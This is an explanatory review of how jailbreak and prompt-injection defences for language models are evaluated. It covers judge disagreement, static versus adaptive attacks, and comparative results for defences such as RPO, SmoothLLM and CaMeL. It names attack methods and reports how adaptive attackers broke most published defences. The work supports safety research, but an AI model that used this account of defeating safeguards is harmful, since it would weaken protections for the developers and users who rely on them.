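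A real attacker can also send the request without disguising it. If they sent Ministral the plain request first and tried one of the 16 attacks only if that failed, they would get harmful output for about 64% of the requests on average, rather than 24.8%.

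## How much does the score depend on the judge?

An attack used text characters to disguise a harmful request about bullying. Yi-1.5-6B, a small open model, misinterpreted the request and gave harmless advice about child support. One of the three judges that Hong and colleagues used counted this answer as a successful attack because it was not a refusal, while the other two counted it as harmless. Enough disagreements like this can change a test's result.

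### What each kind of judge measures

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Any answer that contains none of them counts as harmful. This checks an answer's wording, so a confused or irrelevant answer can count as a success, and a harmful answer that includes a warning can count as a refusal. Hong and colleagues' list includes "is not", which could appear in almost any answer. The lists also differ between papers. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that phrase matching was the second most common method, partly because researchers wanted figures they could compare with earlier ones.

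A trained classifier scores an answer by its content. Commercial moderation services flag hateful, violent or otherwise objectionable text, and may miss dangerous instructions written in a calm tone. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, compares the answer with a description of the harmful behaviour. It counts only clear and substantial instances of that behaviour, not mere discussion of the topic. Classifiers like this are most likely to fail on answers unlike those in their training data.

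Researchers can also give a general language model a rubric, a written definition of harm, and ask it to judge whether answers are harmful. The results can depend on small differences in how the instructions are worded. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Xinran Zhang wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. The rate for these requests moved by 39.6 percentage points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every version, but models with closer scores changed rank.

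A more careful definition of harm may not help if the judge does not apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as harmful. Together, the two studies suggest that model judges can change their verdicts because of irrelevant wording but fail to follow relevant instructions.

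A panel combines several models, which may vote or take different roles in a discussion. It helps most when its members make different mistakes.

Researchers usually check other judges against human labels, but human labellers also need a definition of harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), the labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. Someone who wanted to measure practical danger would have labelled some of those answers differently.

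Ran and colleagues compared 22 automated judges on 50 answers that Vicuna-13B had given under the GCG attack. People had labelled 31 of the answers as harmful. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports:

| Judge | Harmful answers flagged, of 31 | Harmless answers flagged, of 19 | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31 | 0 | 62% |
| Refusal phrases, list from the GCG paper | 31 | 18 | 98% |
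| Refusal phrases, another paper's list | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9 | 0 | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 29 | 3 | 64% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30 | 14 | 88% |
| Most accurate prompted OpenAI model | 31 | 13 | 88% |
| Vote of several judges | 31 | 12 | 86% |

The list that found no successes included "Sure, here is a", a phrase that begins many harmful answers. Llama Guard got five verdicts wrong, but its ASR is almost right because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Fifty answers from one old model under one attack are too few to rank judges in general, but they show that the choice of judge can move the ASR across nearly its whole range.

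### The same answers, judged against two requests

A judge that compares an answer with a request can use either the original request or the rewritten prompt. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues use the original request in their definition of a jailbreak but the rewritten prompt in their formula for the ASR.

Hong and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They reused the answers Qwen3-8B had given to ABJAttack's character descriptions in their comparison of helper models, and ran the HarmBench classifier on each answer twice, once with the original request and once with the full rewritten prompt. Only the classifier's input changed between runs. The last column shows the verdicts of their main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads the answer without either request.

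| Helper model | Harmful, judged against the original request | Harmful, judged against the rewritten prompt | Difference | Harmful, judged from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 92.8% | 86.6 points | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 94% | 84 points | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 83% | 80 points | 27% |
| Vicuna-13B | 18% | 89% | 71 points | 61% |

The GPT-5.2 row covers 97 answers because three attempts failed; the other rows cover 100 each. The choice of request also affects how the helpers rank. Vicuna-13B comes first when the judge uses the original request or the answer alone, but third when it uses the rewritten prompt.

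Both the original request and the rewritten prompt can mislead the classifier. In one case, the attack turned a request about breaking into a network into a profile of a deceptive technician. The model analysed the profile and described a dangerous technical task. The classifier labelled this answer harmless when given the original request but harmful when given the rewritten prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini also labelled it harmful. In another case, the rewritten prompt described a suspicious character connected with misinformation, and the model gave only a general analysis of that character. The classifier labelled the answer harmful when given the rewritten prompt, perhaps because the prompt looked suspicious, while the other two methods labelled it harmless.

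Giving the judge only the answer avoids both problems, but without the request, the judge cannot assess whether the answer gives the attacker what they asked for. Hong and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so the experiment does not show which column is most accurate. ABJAttack also changes requests much more than many attacks do, so the gap would probably be smaller for an attack that leaves the original request readable, such as GCG.

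### When the judge reverses the result

The judge can even determine whether a defence appears to help or harm. Hong and colleagues tested RPO, the computer-optimised string that developers attach to prompts, on five open models with 20 attacks. Their three judges gave these defence gains, where a negative figure means that the ASR rose:

| Judge | Average gain from RPO | 95% confidence interval |
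|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reading only the answer | −3.2 points | −4.3 to −2.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.8 points | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Refusal phrases | +2.0 points | 0.7 to 3.5 |

RPO made the models less safe according to the first judge, had no clear effect according to the second, and made them slightly safer according to the third. The first and third intervals exclude zero, so each result would look statistically sound if a paper reported it alone. But Hong and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 100 requests while keeping each judge's verdicts fixed, so they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, not a judge's systematic errors.

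Some simple algebra shows when a judge's errors can reverse a result. Let $A$ be the true share of harmful answers. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The ASR it reports is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = sA + f(1-A) = f + (s-f)A$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same with and without the defence, the measured gain is

$$(s-f)(A_0 - A_1)$$

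where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the true rates without and with the defence. A judge that flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones will then understate the gain but keep its sign. For example, if $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 20%, a true fall from 40% to 10% looks like a fall from 48% to 27%.

A defence may also change how easy the answers are to judge. Suppose the defended model writes strange but harmless answers, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of them instead of 20%. The measured ASR with the defence is then 45%, and a true 30-point reduction is measured as 3 points. If the judge wrongly flagged half of them, the defence would appear to make the model less safe.

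Something similar may have happened with RPO. If its string led models to add warnings to answers that were still harmful, the phrase list would have counted some of those answers as refusals. Hong and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the judges may also disagree because they define harm differently. Such effects can easily reverse a gain of two or three points but are much less likely to reverse a gain of thirty.

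### How well judges agree with people

Xu and colleagues compared seven automated judges with three experts' labels on 300 examples from JailbreakBench. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, two prompts for a general model (one asking for a yes-or-no verdict and one for a score from 1 to 10), two trained classifiers, a judge that checks answers at several levels, and a multi-agent panel.

They used several measures of agreement. One is the gap between the judge's ASR and the human ASR, which can be small even if many verdicts are wrong, as with Llama Guard above. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags:

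$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The panel reached an F1 of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and its ASR was within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, or about one example in 300. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.90, and its ASR was off by 8.33 points. The prompt for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66 points and did worse than the prompt for a score.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, beyond what they would reach by chance:

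$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{A} - \bar{A}_e}{1 - \bar{A}_e}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an example, and $\bar{A}_e$ is the share expected by chance. If half of all labels are "harmful", chance agreement is 50%, so actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of 0.84. The human experts also had a kappa of 0.84. The panel and Llama Guard both reached 0.80, although their F1 scores differed. Llama Guard was 47 times faster than the panel and used about an eighteenth as many tokens.

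These are good results, but a judge that does well on one collection of answers may do badly on another. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with 100 HarmBench requests, four open models and five ways of sending the requests, including GCG and PAIR. They ran a trained judge called StrongREJECT on the answers, then had people label 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. People agreed that only 1,437 of these, about 22%, were harmful.

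The researchers then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They would do better on an ordinary test, because this sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful and left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would have scored correctly. But ASRs depend on the flagged answers, so a judge that cannot tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones will give a misleading rate.

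A judge's false alarms distort the score much more when an attack can make repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who gets 100 harmless answers to a request has about a 63% chance that at least one will be counted as a success, assuming that the errors are independent. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. Another, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it may find prompts whose harmless answers are wrongly flagged instead of prompts that produce harmful answers.

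A judge's verdict can also depend on the style of an answer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) retested four trained judges after changing the style of the answers, and small changes increased the share of missed harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points for a single judge. This is a particular concern for defences that rewrite answers or lead the model to add warnings, because they change the style by design.

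Newer judges still give different scores. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, used two recent safety models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, as judges. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by about 30% for two of the target models.

Model judges can do much better on some tasks. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents, compared Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with three human raters for each of 200 examples. In one of the more ambiguous conditions, kappa for whether the attack had succeeded was 0.87 between models and people and 0.80 among people. One likely reason is that it is easier to see whether an agent followed a hostile instruction than to decide whether text is harmful. Agreement on utility was much lower, at 0.54 between models and people and 0.51 among people.

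### What would make the scores more reliable

The most direct way to correct for the judge's errors is to have people label a sample of answers from each test. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. If a judge reports an ASR of 80% but only 40% of the answers it flags are harmful, the corrected rate is 32%. This correction can only lower the ASR, because it ignores harmful answers the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to label some answers the judge marked as safe.

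To compare defences, researchers would need a separate labelled sample for each defence, and ideally for each attack, because the judge's errors may differ from one defence to another. With 100 labelled answers and a precision of about 50%, the margin of error is still roughly ten points either way. That is accurate enough to detect a badly misleading judge, but not to distinguish two defences that differ by three points.

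Panels are cheaper than human judges, and Xu and colleagues' results support using them, but adding judges does not always help. In Ran and colleagues' test, Llama Guard alone was correct on 90% of answers, while a vote that combined it with less accurate judges was correct on 76%. In their attack experiments, Xu and colleagues had a prompted GPT-4o and Llama Guard each judge the answers, and people settled the disagreements. This concentrates human effort on the doubtful cases, but nobody checks an answer when both models make the same mistake.

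Graded scales address a different problem, which is that a yes-or-no verdict does not show what threshold the judge used. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers used five levels, from explicit refusal (1) to full compliance (5). Answers counted as harmful from level 3, which covers partial answers with significant caveats. Another researcher could reasonably count only levels 4 and 5 and get a lower ASR from the same labels. If a paper reports how many answers fall at each level, readers can apply their own threshold and see whether a defence stops harmful answers or only makes them more hesitant. However, a scale does not correct a judge that misreads the answers.

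Publishing the raw answers is probably the most useful step, because it lets other researchers apply all of these remedies later. They can run a better judge or collect human labels without repeating the attacks, even after a company has withdrawn the model. Hong and colleagues released 166,200 answers to harmful requests, with the settings and the judges' verdicts for each. Such a release also makes harmful text and working attacks public. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think the benefits for checking defences and identifying misleading safety measurements justify it.

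## Why do fixed attack sets overstate a defence?

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that testers run. A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts, while an adaptive test changes the attack in response to the defence. The same defence can therefore have a low attack success rate (ASR) in a static test and a high ASR in an adaptive one. Back-translation, for example, stopped most ready-made PAIR prompts but did much worse once PAIR could adjust its prompts to the defended system's replies.

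### The average and the worst case

A static test usually reports a defence's average failure rate over a list of known attacks. That is the right figure for the many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot with a prompt they found online, since a defence that stops those prompts will stop them. But a determined attacker drops the attacks that fail, keeps the ones that work, and may need to succeed only once.

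*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between random testing and deliberate search with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks like one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure deliberately may still find it.

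Let $K$ be the list of known attacks, $\mathcal{A}$ everything an attacker could try, and $\text{ASR}(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$ against the defence. Then

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{a\in K}\text{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in K}\text{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\text{ASR}(a)$$

Suppose nine known attacks never work against a defence and a tenth works 30% of the time. The average success rate is 3% and the maximum is 30%, but an attack written for this defence might reach 80%. Nobody can calculate the worst case, because nobody can list every possible attack. A test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, which a better attack would raise.

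Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still rely on a secret, as encryption relies on a key, but Carlini and colleagues add that the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) measures separately how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence and from probing the model more times. The experiment kept the defence fixed and varied the number of probes the attacker could use to choose an attack. On Gemma 3, attacks chosen without regard to the defence left a risk of 0.53 with four probes and 0.57 with sixteen. Attacks chosen with the defence in mind reached 0.85 with only four, so knowing the defence helped far more than quadrupling the number of probes. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 for both kinds of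 attack.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem in programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradients that existing attacks followed, which left most of the underlying weakness in place. Attacks adjusted for this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

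Carlini and colleagues, among others, then published guidelines telling researchers to state what the attacker knows and can do, and to try as hard as possible to break their own defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose. Researchers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

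That conclusion makes defences hard to rank. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless ranks defences for image classifiers, using the same four attacks on every entry and publishing the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard lists the lower figure in a separate column. It also shows a warning when the standard result looks unreliable. One defence had 52.4% accuracy under attack in its developers' own evaluation. The four standard attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack reduced it to 7.4%.

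RobustBench achieves this partly by refusing entries that its attacks cannot test properly. It excludes classifiers that give attackers no usable gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation on each input. SmoothLLM, which changes characters at random, would break the rule on randomness, and a filter that blocks forbidden words would give an attacker no usable gradients. Image researchers also have a natural way to limit the attacker, which is to let each pixel change only by a small fixed amount. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing language models, points out that text has no equivalent limit, because a realistic attacker can write almost anything.

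### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive testing

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported what happened when they adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got above 90% for most of them. They used automated search with a large computing budget, and for many of the defences also human testers. The table gives the results of the automated attacks:

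| Kind of defence | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | ASR above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | ASR 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | ASR 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Failed in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | ASR 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% for each |
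| Filtering | PIGuard | ASR 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Failed in every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | ASR 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. MELON depends on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about, but an attack with no information about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 95%.

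The human testers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. But the 100% counts a success by anyone, so it measures what a large, motivated crowd can do and is weak evidence of what a single attacker could do.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the defences. There was no unified evaluation procedure, so they mostly used the test from each defence's original paper. For instance, they tested RPO on harmful requests from HarmBench, and PIGuard on prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent uses tools such as email and banking. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not mean it is a better defence than RPO. They also tested only whether each defence breaks, not how much effort it takes to break.

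The original near-zero figures may still be correct. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also retests published defences with an attacker who knows them, describes its retest as harder than the tests the defences originally faced, not as a correction of the earlier papers. A low ASR on old attacks does not show that a defence protects against new ones.

### Why realism and comparability pull apart

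Static tests overstate some defences more than others, so they can rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in the static tests. But when the researchers trained an attacker against each defended model, the attack success rate was 57.4% with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

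Adaptive tests have the opposite problem. Each defence faces a different attack, so the result depends on the attacker's skill, time and money. If an expert team spends a month attacking one defence and another defence's developers spend an afternoon attacking their own, the second defence will probably have the lower ASR even if it is weaker. Chao and colleagues accepted this limitation in JailbreakBench. They standardised how researchers run defences but left the attacks open, because they expected a proper attack to differ from one defence to the next.

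Two filters that appear in two separate studies show how much the attacker matters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, also tested PIGuard and Protect AI in AgentDojo, but with a much weaker attacker than the one Nasr and colleagues used. It learned only whether each attempt had worked, and had a small budget. The figures from Ma and colleagues are for GPT-4o-mini:

| Filter | Static ASR, Ma and colleagues | Adaptive ASR, Ma and colleagues | Adaptive ASR, Nasr and colleagues |
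|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | above 90% |

PIGuard looks better than the other filter in the static test, worse against the weak adaptive attacker and better again against the strong one. Other settings also differed between the studies, so these changes may not be due only to the attacker. Still, knowing only that both filters passed an adaptive test, or that both failed one, would help very little in choosing which to install.

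### Equal budgets and independent testers

Researchers can address this by standardising the attack procedure and letting the attacks vary. Ma and colleagues give every defence the same automated attacker, which gets six rounds to improve each injection. They consider the tests by Nasr and colleagues a valuable check of the worst case, but object that people often helped create the attacks, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests or run them on a large scale.

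Across ten defences and five target models, the small budget exposed several defences that had looked strong in static tests. Progent and ROPE, which limit what an agent is allowed to do, still kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task, and CaMeL, which works in a similar way, was the most effective defence overall. Hostile text may still mislead the model, but the surrounding software blocks the forbidden action. CaMeL also reduced utility the most on four of the five models, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Limiting an agent's actions suits prompt injection much better than jailbreaks, since a chatbot that writes a phishing email takes no action that such software could block.

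*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each outgoing answer let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not apply to jailbreaks, because a program can recognise a known secret far more easily than harmful advice. But it does show that some defences can withstand a persistent adaptive attacker, so adaptive tests can reveal differences between defences.

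Attacks with the same budget can differ widely in strength. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same budget as their own. Against a filter called DataFilter, the best of the four reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.7%, while their own method reached 33.4%. A team with only the older methods would have concluded that DataFilter was nearly secure. But their method was not the strongest against another defence, DRIFT, so running several methods and reporting the highest ASR for each defence would be safer.

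That maximum should include the static attacks. An attacker who can adapt can also reuse an old prompt, so the true adaptive ASR can never be lower than the static one. When a paper reports a lower adaptive ASR, either the adaptive attack was too weak or the rules stopped it from reusing old prompts. Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the starting ones, so some of their adaptive figures are below the static ones.

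Adaptive tests are also hard to run at scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50% for defences with low static rates, including PIGuard and MELON. The researchers ran the static tests on 420 cases, but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had chosen as vulnerable. Part of the gap between the static and adaptive rates could therefore come from the choice of cases.

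Independent testing addresses a different weakness: people rarely try their hardest to break their own defences. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) retested Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind reached only 2.6%. They treat this as one small data point because they used a single hand-written template on a weak model. By the reasoning above, the 2.6% is better evidence about the template than about Progent. They also note that defences which restrict an agent's actions still have no standard, independent adaptive test.

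Any such test would need to be repeated regularly, because both the attacking and defended models change. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the measured resistance of the defending models fell as the attacking model became stronger. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attack success fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a point release.

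### Measuring the cost of an attack

Researchers can report the ASR as a curve against effort instead of at one fixed budget. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Any one of those figures alone would give a misleading impression of the model.

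The number of attempts is a crude measure of an attacker's effort, because one attempt may need thousands of times as much computation as another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the ASR against the total number of arithmetic operations, including those of any helper model and the judge. This borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or a cipher by the effort needed to break it. The paper's main summary measure is the computation an attack needs to reach an ASR of 50%.

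Measured this way, attacking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GCG took 20 times as much computation as attacking the half-billion-parameter version. Much of the increase comes from each step taking more computation on a larger model. An attack that uses ready-made templates, and so needs little computation, took only 2.8 times as much on the larger model.

Curves can also cross, and then no single ranking exists. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original resisted better at first, but the safety-trained version overtook it as the attacker used more computation. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was worse throughout, with a final ASR of 67% against the original's 36%. None of these attacks was adapted to a defence, and each had at most ten steps, so a better attacker would probably need less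 computation than the curves suggest.

A defence that only makes attacks more expensive is still useful if attackers have limited budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to raise the cost enough to deter realistic attackers, and need not achieve perfect robustness. Nasr and colleagues are stricter and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day, although they agree that filters usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

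How much the extra effort matters depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Someone who wants a phishing email may give up after an hour and write it themselves, but someone who wants help with a weapon may not. It also depends on whether each attacker has to repeat the work. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer blocks it. An attacker can also reduce the computation by developing the attack on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed GCG strings on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tried them on Qwen3-8B, a model about 16 times larger. The strings worked for 15% of the requests, and further computation on the small model barely raised that figure.

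## What do studies that test many defences under the same conditions find?

Instead of the original papers, someone choosing a defence can use studies that test many defences on the same models and requests, with the same attacks and judge. Four studies do this on a useful scale: the "systematization" papers by Wang, Ji and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; and Hong and colleagues; and *PandaGuard*, a testing framework and benchmark by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025). Niloy and Rahaman's comparison of seven models adds little here, because its test of a safety reminder used only 20 attack prompts.

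| Study | Models used to test defences | Attacks | Defences | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 49 | 19 | 9 | The judge gives the answer 10 out of 10 for harm |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | 2 | 9 | 9, four of them in two versions | GPT-4o gives the answer 5 out of 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 | 13 | 5 | GPT-4o and Llama Guard call it harmful; people settle disagreements |
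| Hong and colleagues | 11 | 20 | 9 | GPT-4.1 mini calls the answer harmful |

Shen and colleagues cover by far the most models. On average, adding a defence cut a model's attack success rate (ASR) by about a third to a half. But the models differed by more than that with no added defence. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B were above 20%. Halving the ASRs of the weaker models would still leave them above 10%. Defences helped less with some kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud and breaches of privacy.

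Those ASRs are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if it got the maximum harm score. The researchers also used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wherever an attack or defence needed a helper model. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may have weakened methods whose inventors used a better helper.

### Protection and usefulness on the same systems

Hong and colleagues measured what each defence prevented and how much it damaged the model's abilities. To measure the damage, they used 100 multiple-choice questions, half from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and half from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They also used 100 prompts each from FollowBench and IFEval, which check whether a written answer follows detailed instructions, such as a required format.

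These are the results for five defences on six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Without a defence, the average ASR was about 26.5% and the models answered 89.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

| Defence | ASR with the defence | Defence gain | Multiple choice | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
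| Output filter | 2.7% | 23.8 | −60.6 | −71.5 | −54.1 |
| Back-translation | 4.6% | 22.0 | −78.5 | −51.9 | −60.0 |
| Input filter | 9.9% | 16.8 | −69.0 | −86.1 | −62.6 |
| JailGuard | 16.5% | 10.0 | −18.2 | −30.8 | −12.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 22.8% | 3.8 | −2.8 | −5.9 | −9.7 |

The three defences that stopped the most attacks left the models almost useless. But this result is weaker evidence about filters in general than it seems, because of how the researchers built the two filters.

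The output filter first searches the answer for a refusal phrase and, if it finds none, replaces the whole answer with a refusal. Only answers that contain a refusal phrase reach the second step, a search for ten words such as "weapon" and "virus". Normal helpful answers usually contain no refusal phrase, so a model with this filter refuses almost everything.

The input filter applies the same first step to prompts. Few people write "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" in a question, so the filter usually replaces the question with "[REDACTED]". Hong and colleagues describe the input filter as deliberately conservative. A jailbreak prompt that forbids the model to say "I cannot" contains the phrase, so it can pass. Neither filter resembles a trained guard model.

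Back-translation has a similar problem. The original method uses its guess at the request only as a test, and if the request passes, the user still gets the model's first answer. This study's settings include an option to return the answer to the guessed request instead. An exam question can't be reconstructed from an answer like "B", so if the researchers switched this option on, that would explain why accuracy fell to about 11%, which is worse than guessing among four options. It would also explain why refusals on the multiple-choice questions rose by only 5.3 points.

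PrimeGuard gave the best combination of protection and usefulness. It has a model assess the risk of a request before deciding how to handle it. On five small open models, it cut the ASR from 37.9% to 6.9%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.0 points, the FollowBench score by 11.7 and the IFEval score by 9.9. Hong and colleagues ran PrimeGuard only on open models, so its effect on the hosted models is unknown, although Wang, Ji and colleagues list it as usable with black-box access.

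Two other defences for open models did little harm and little good. GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, gained 1.3 points. The study's perplexity filter, which chooses between candidate answers instead of screening prompts, gained 2.7 points.

### How a defence can produce a harmful answer

A defence can turn an answer that would have been safe into a harmful one. Hong and colleagues call this backfire, and they could measure it because they compared the results for each request with and without the defence. Let $S$ be the share of requests for which the defence turns a harmful answer into a safe one, and $B$ the share for which it does the reverse. Then

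$$\text{defence gain} = S - B$$

For SmoothLLM on the hosted models, the gain was 3.8 points and $B$ was 6.7%, so $S$ must have been about 10.5%. SmoothLLM stopped nearly three times as many harmful answers as the gain suggests, then lost most of the benefit by causing new ones. RPO, the computer-optimised protective string, is more extreme. It made about 14.5% of the answers safe and 17.7% harmful, for a gain of −3.2 points with the study's main judge. (Other judges disagreed about the sign.)

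Some of these backfires are noise. An output filter can only pass an answer or replace it with a refusal, so it should never cause harm, yet its backfire rate was 1.0% on the hosted models. Rates near 1% probably reflect small differences between runs. When an attack adjusts its prompts to the defended system, it is also unclear whether a new harmful answer comes from the defence or from a different prompt.

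Plain requests avoid that ambiguity because they involve no attack. RPO still backfired on 19.5% of them, and SmoothLLM backfired on 11.3% with the open models and 2.3% with the hosted ones.

Hong and colleagues don't establish the causes. A request with SmoothLLM's random typing errors may no longer resemble the requests that the model learned to refuse, even though the model can still work out what it means. For RPO, a possible cause is that its string was found using Llama 2's prompt format, and none of the five target models was Llama 2.

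GradSafe backfired on 6.6% of plain requests, which is harder to explain because it is supposed to either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged. The software around the detector may have changed how the models ran.

RPO's effect also varied widely between attacks, which its average does not show. It lowered the ASR by 36.2 points against both GPTFuzzer and IFSJ, which had been among the most successful attacks. Against four others, it raised the ASR by between 14.6 and 25.5 points. One of these was GCG, which had succeeded only 8.2% of the time without a defence. A developer worried about GPTFuzzer or IFSJ might therefore reasonably want RPO, but it is a poor choice for one who expects GCG.

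### The same defence against different attacks

Xu and colleagues report results separately for each attack. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their measure is the relative reduction in ASR. Here are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, with averages over all 13 attacks calculated from the published figures:

| Attack | SelfReminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit Breakers |
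|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 91% |
| PAIR | 78% | 0% | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 99% | 0% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| CodeAttacker | 93% | 93% | 100% | 31% | 29% |
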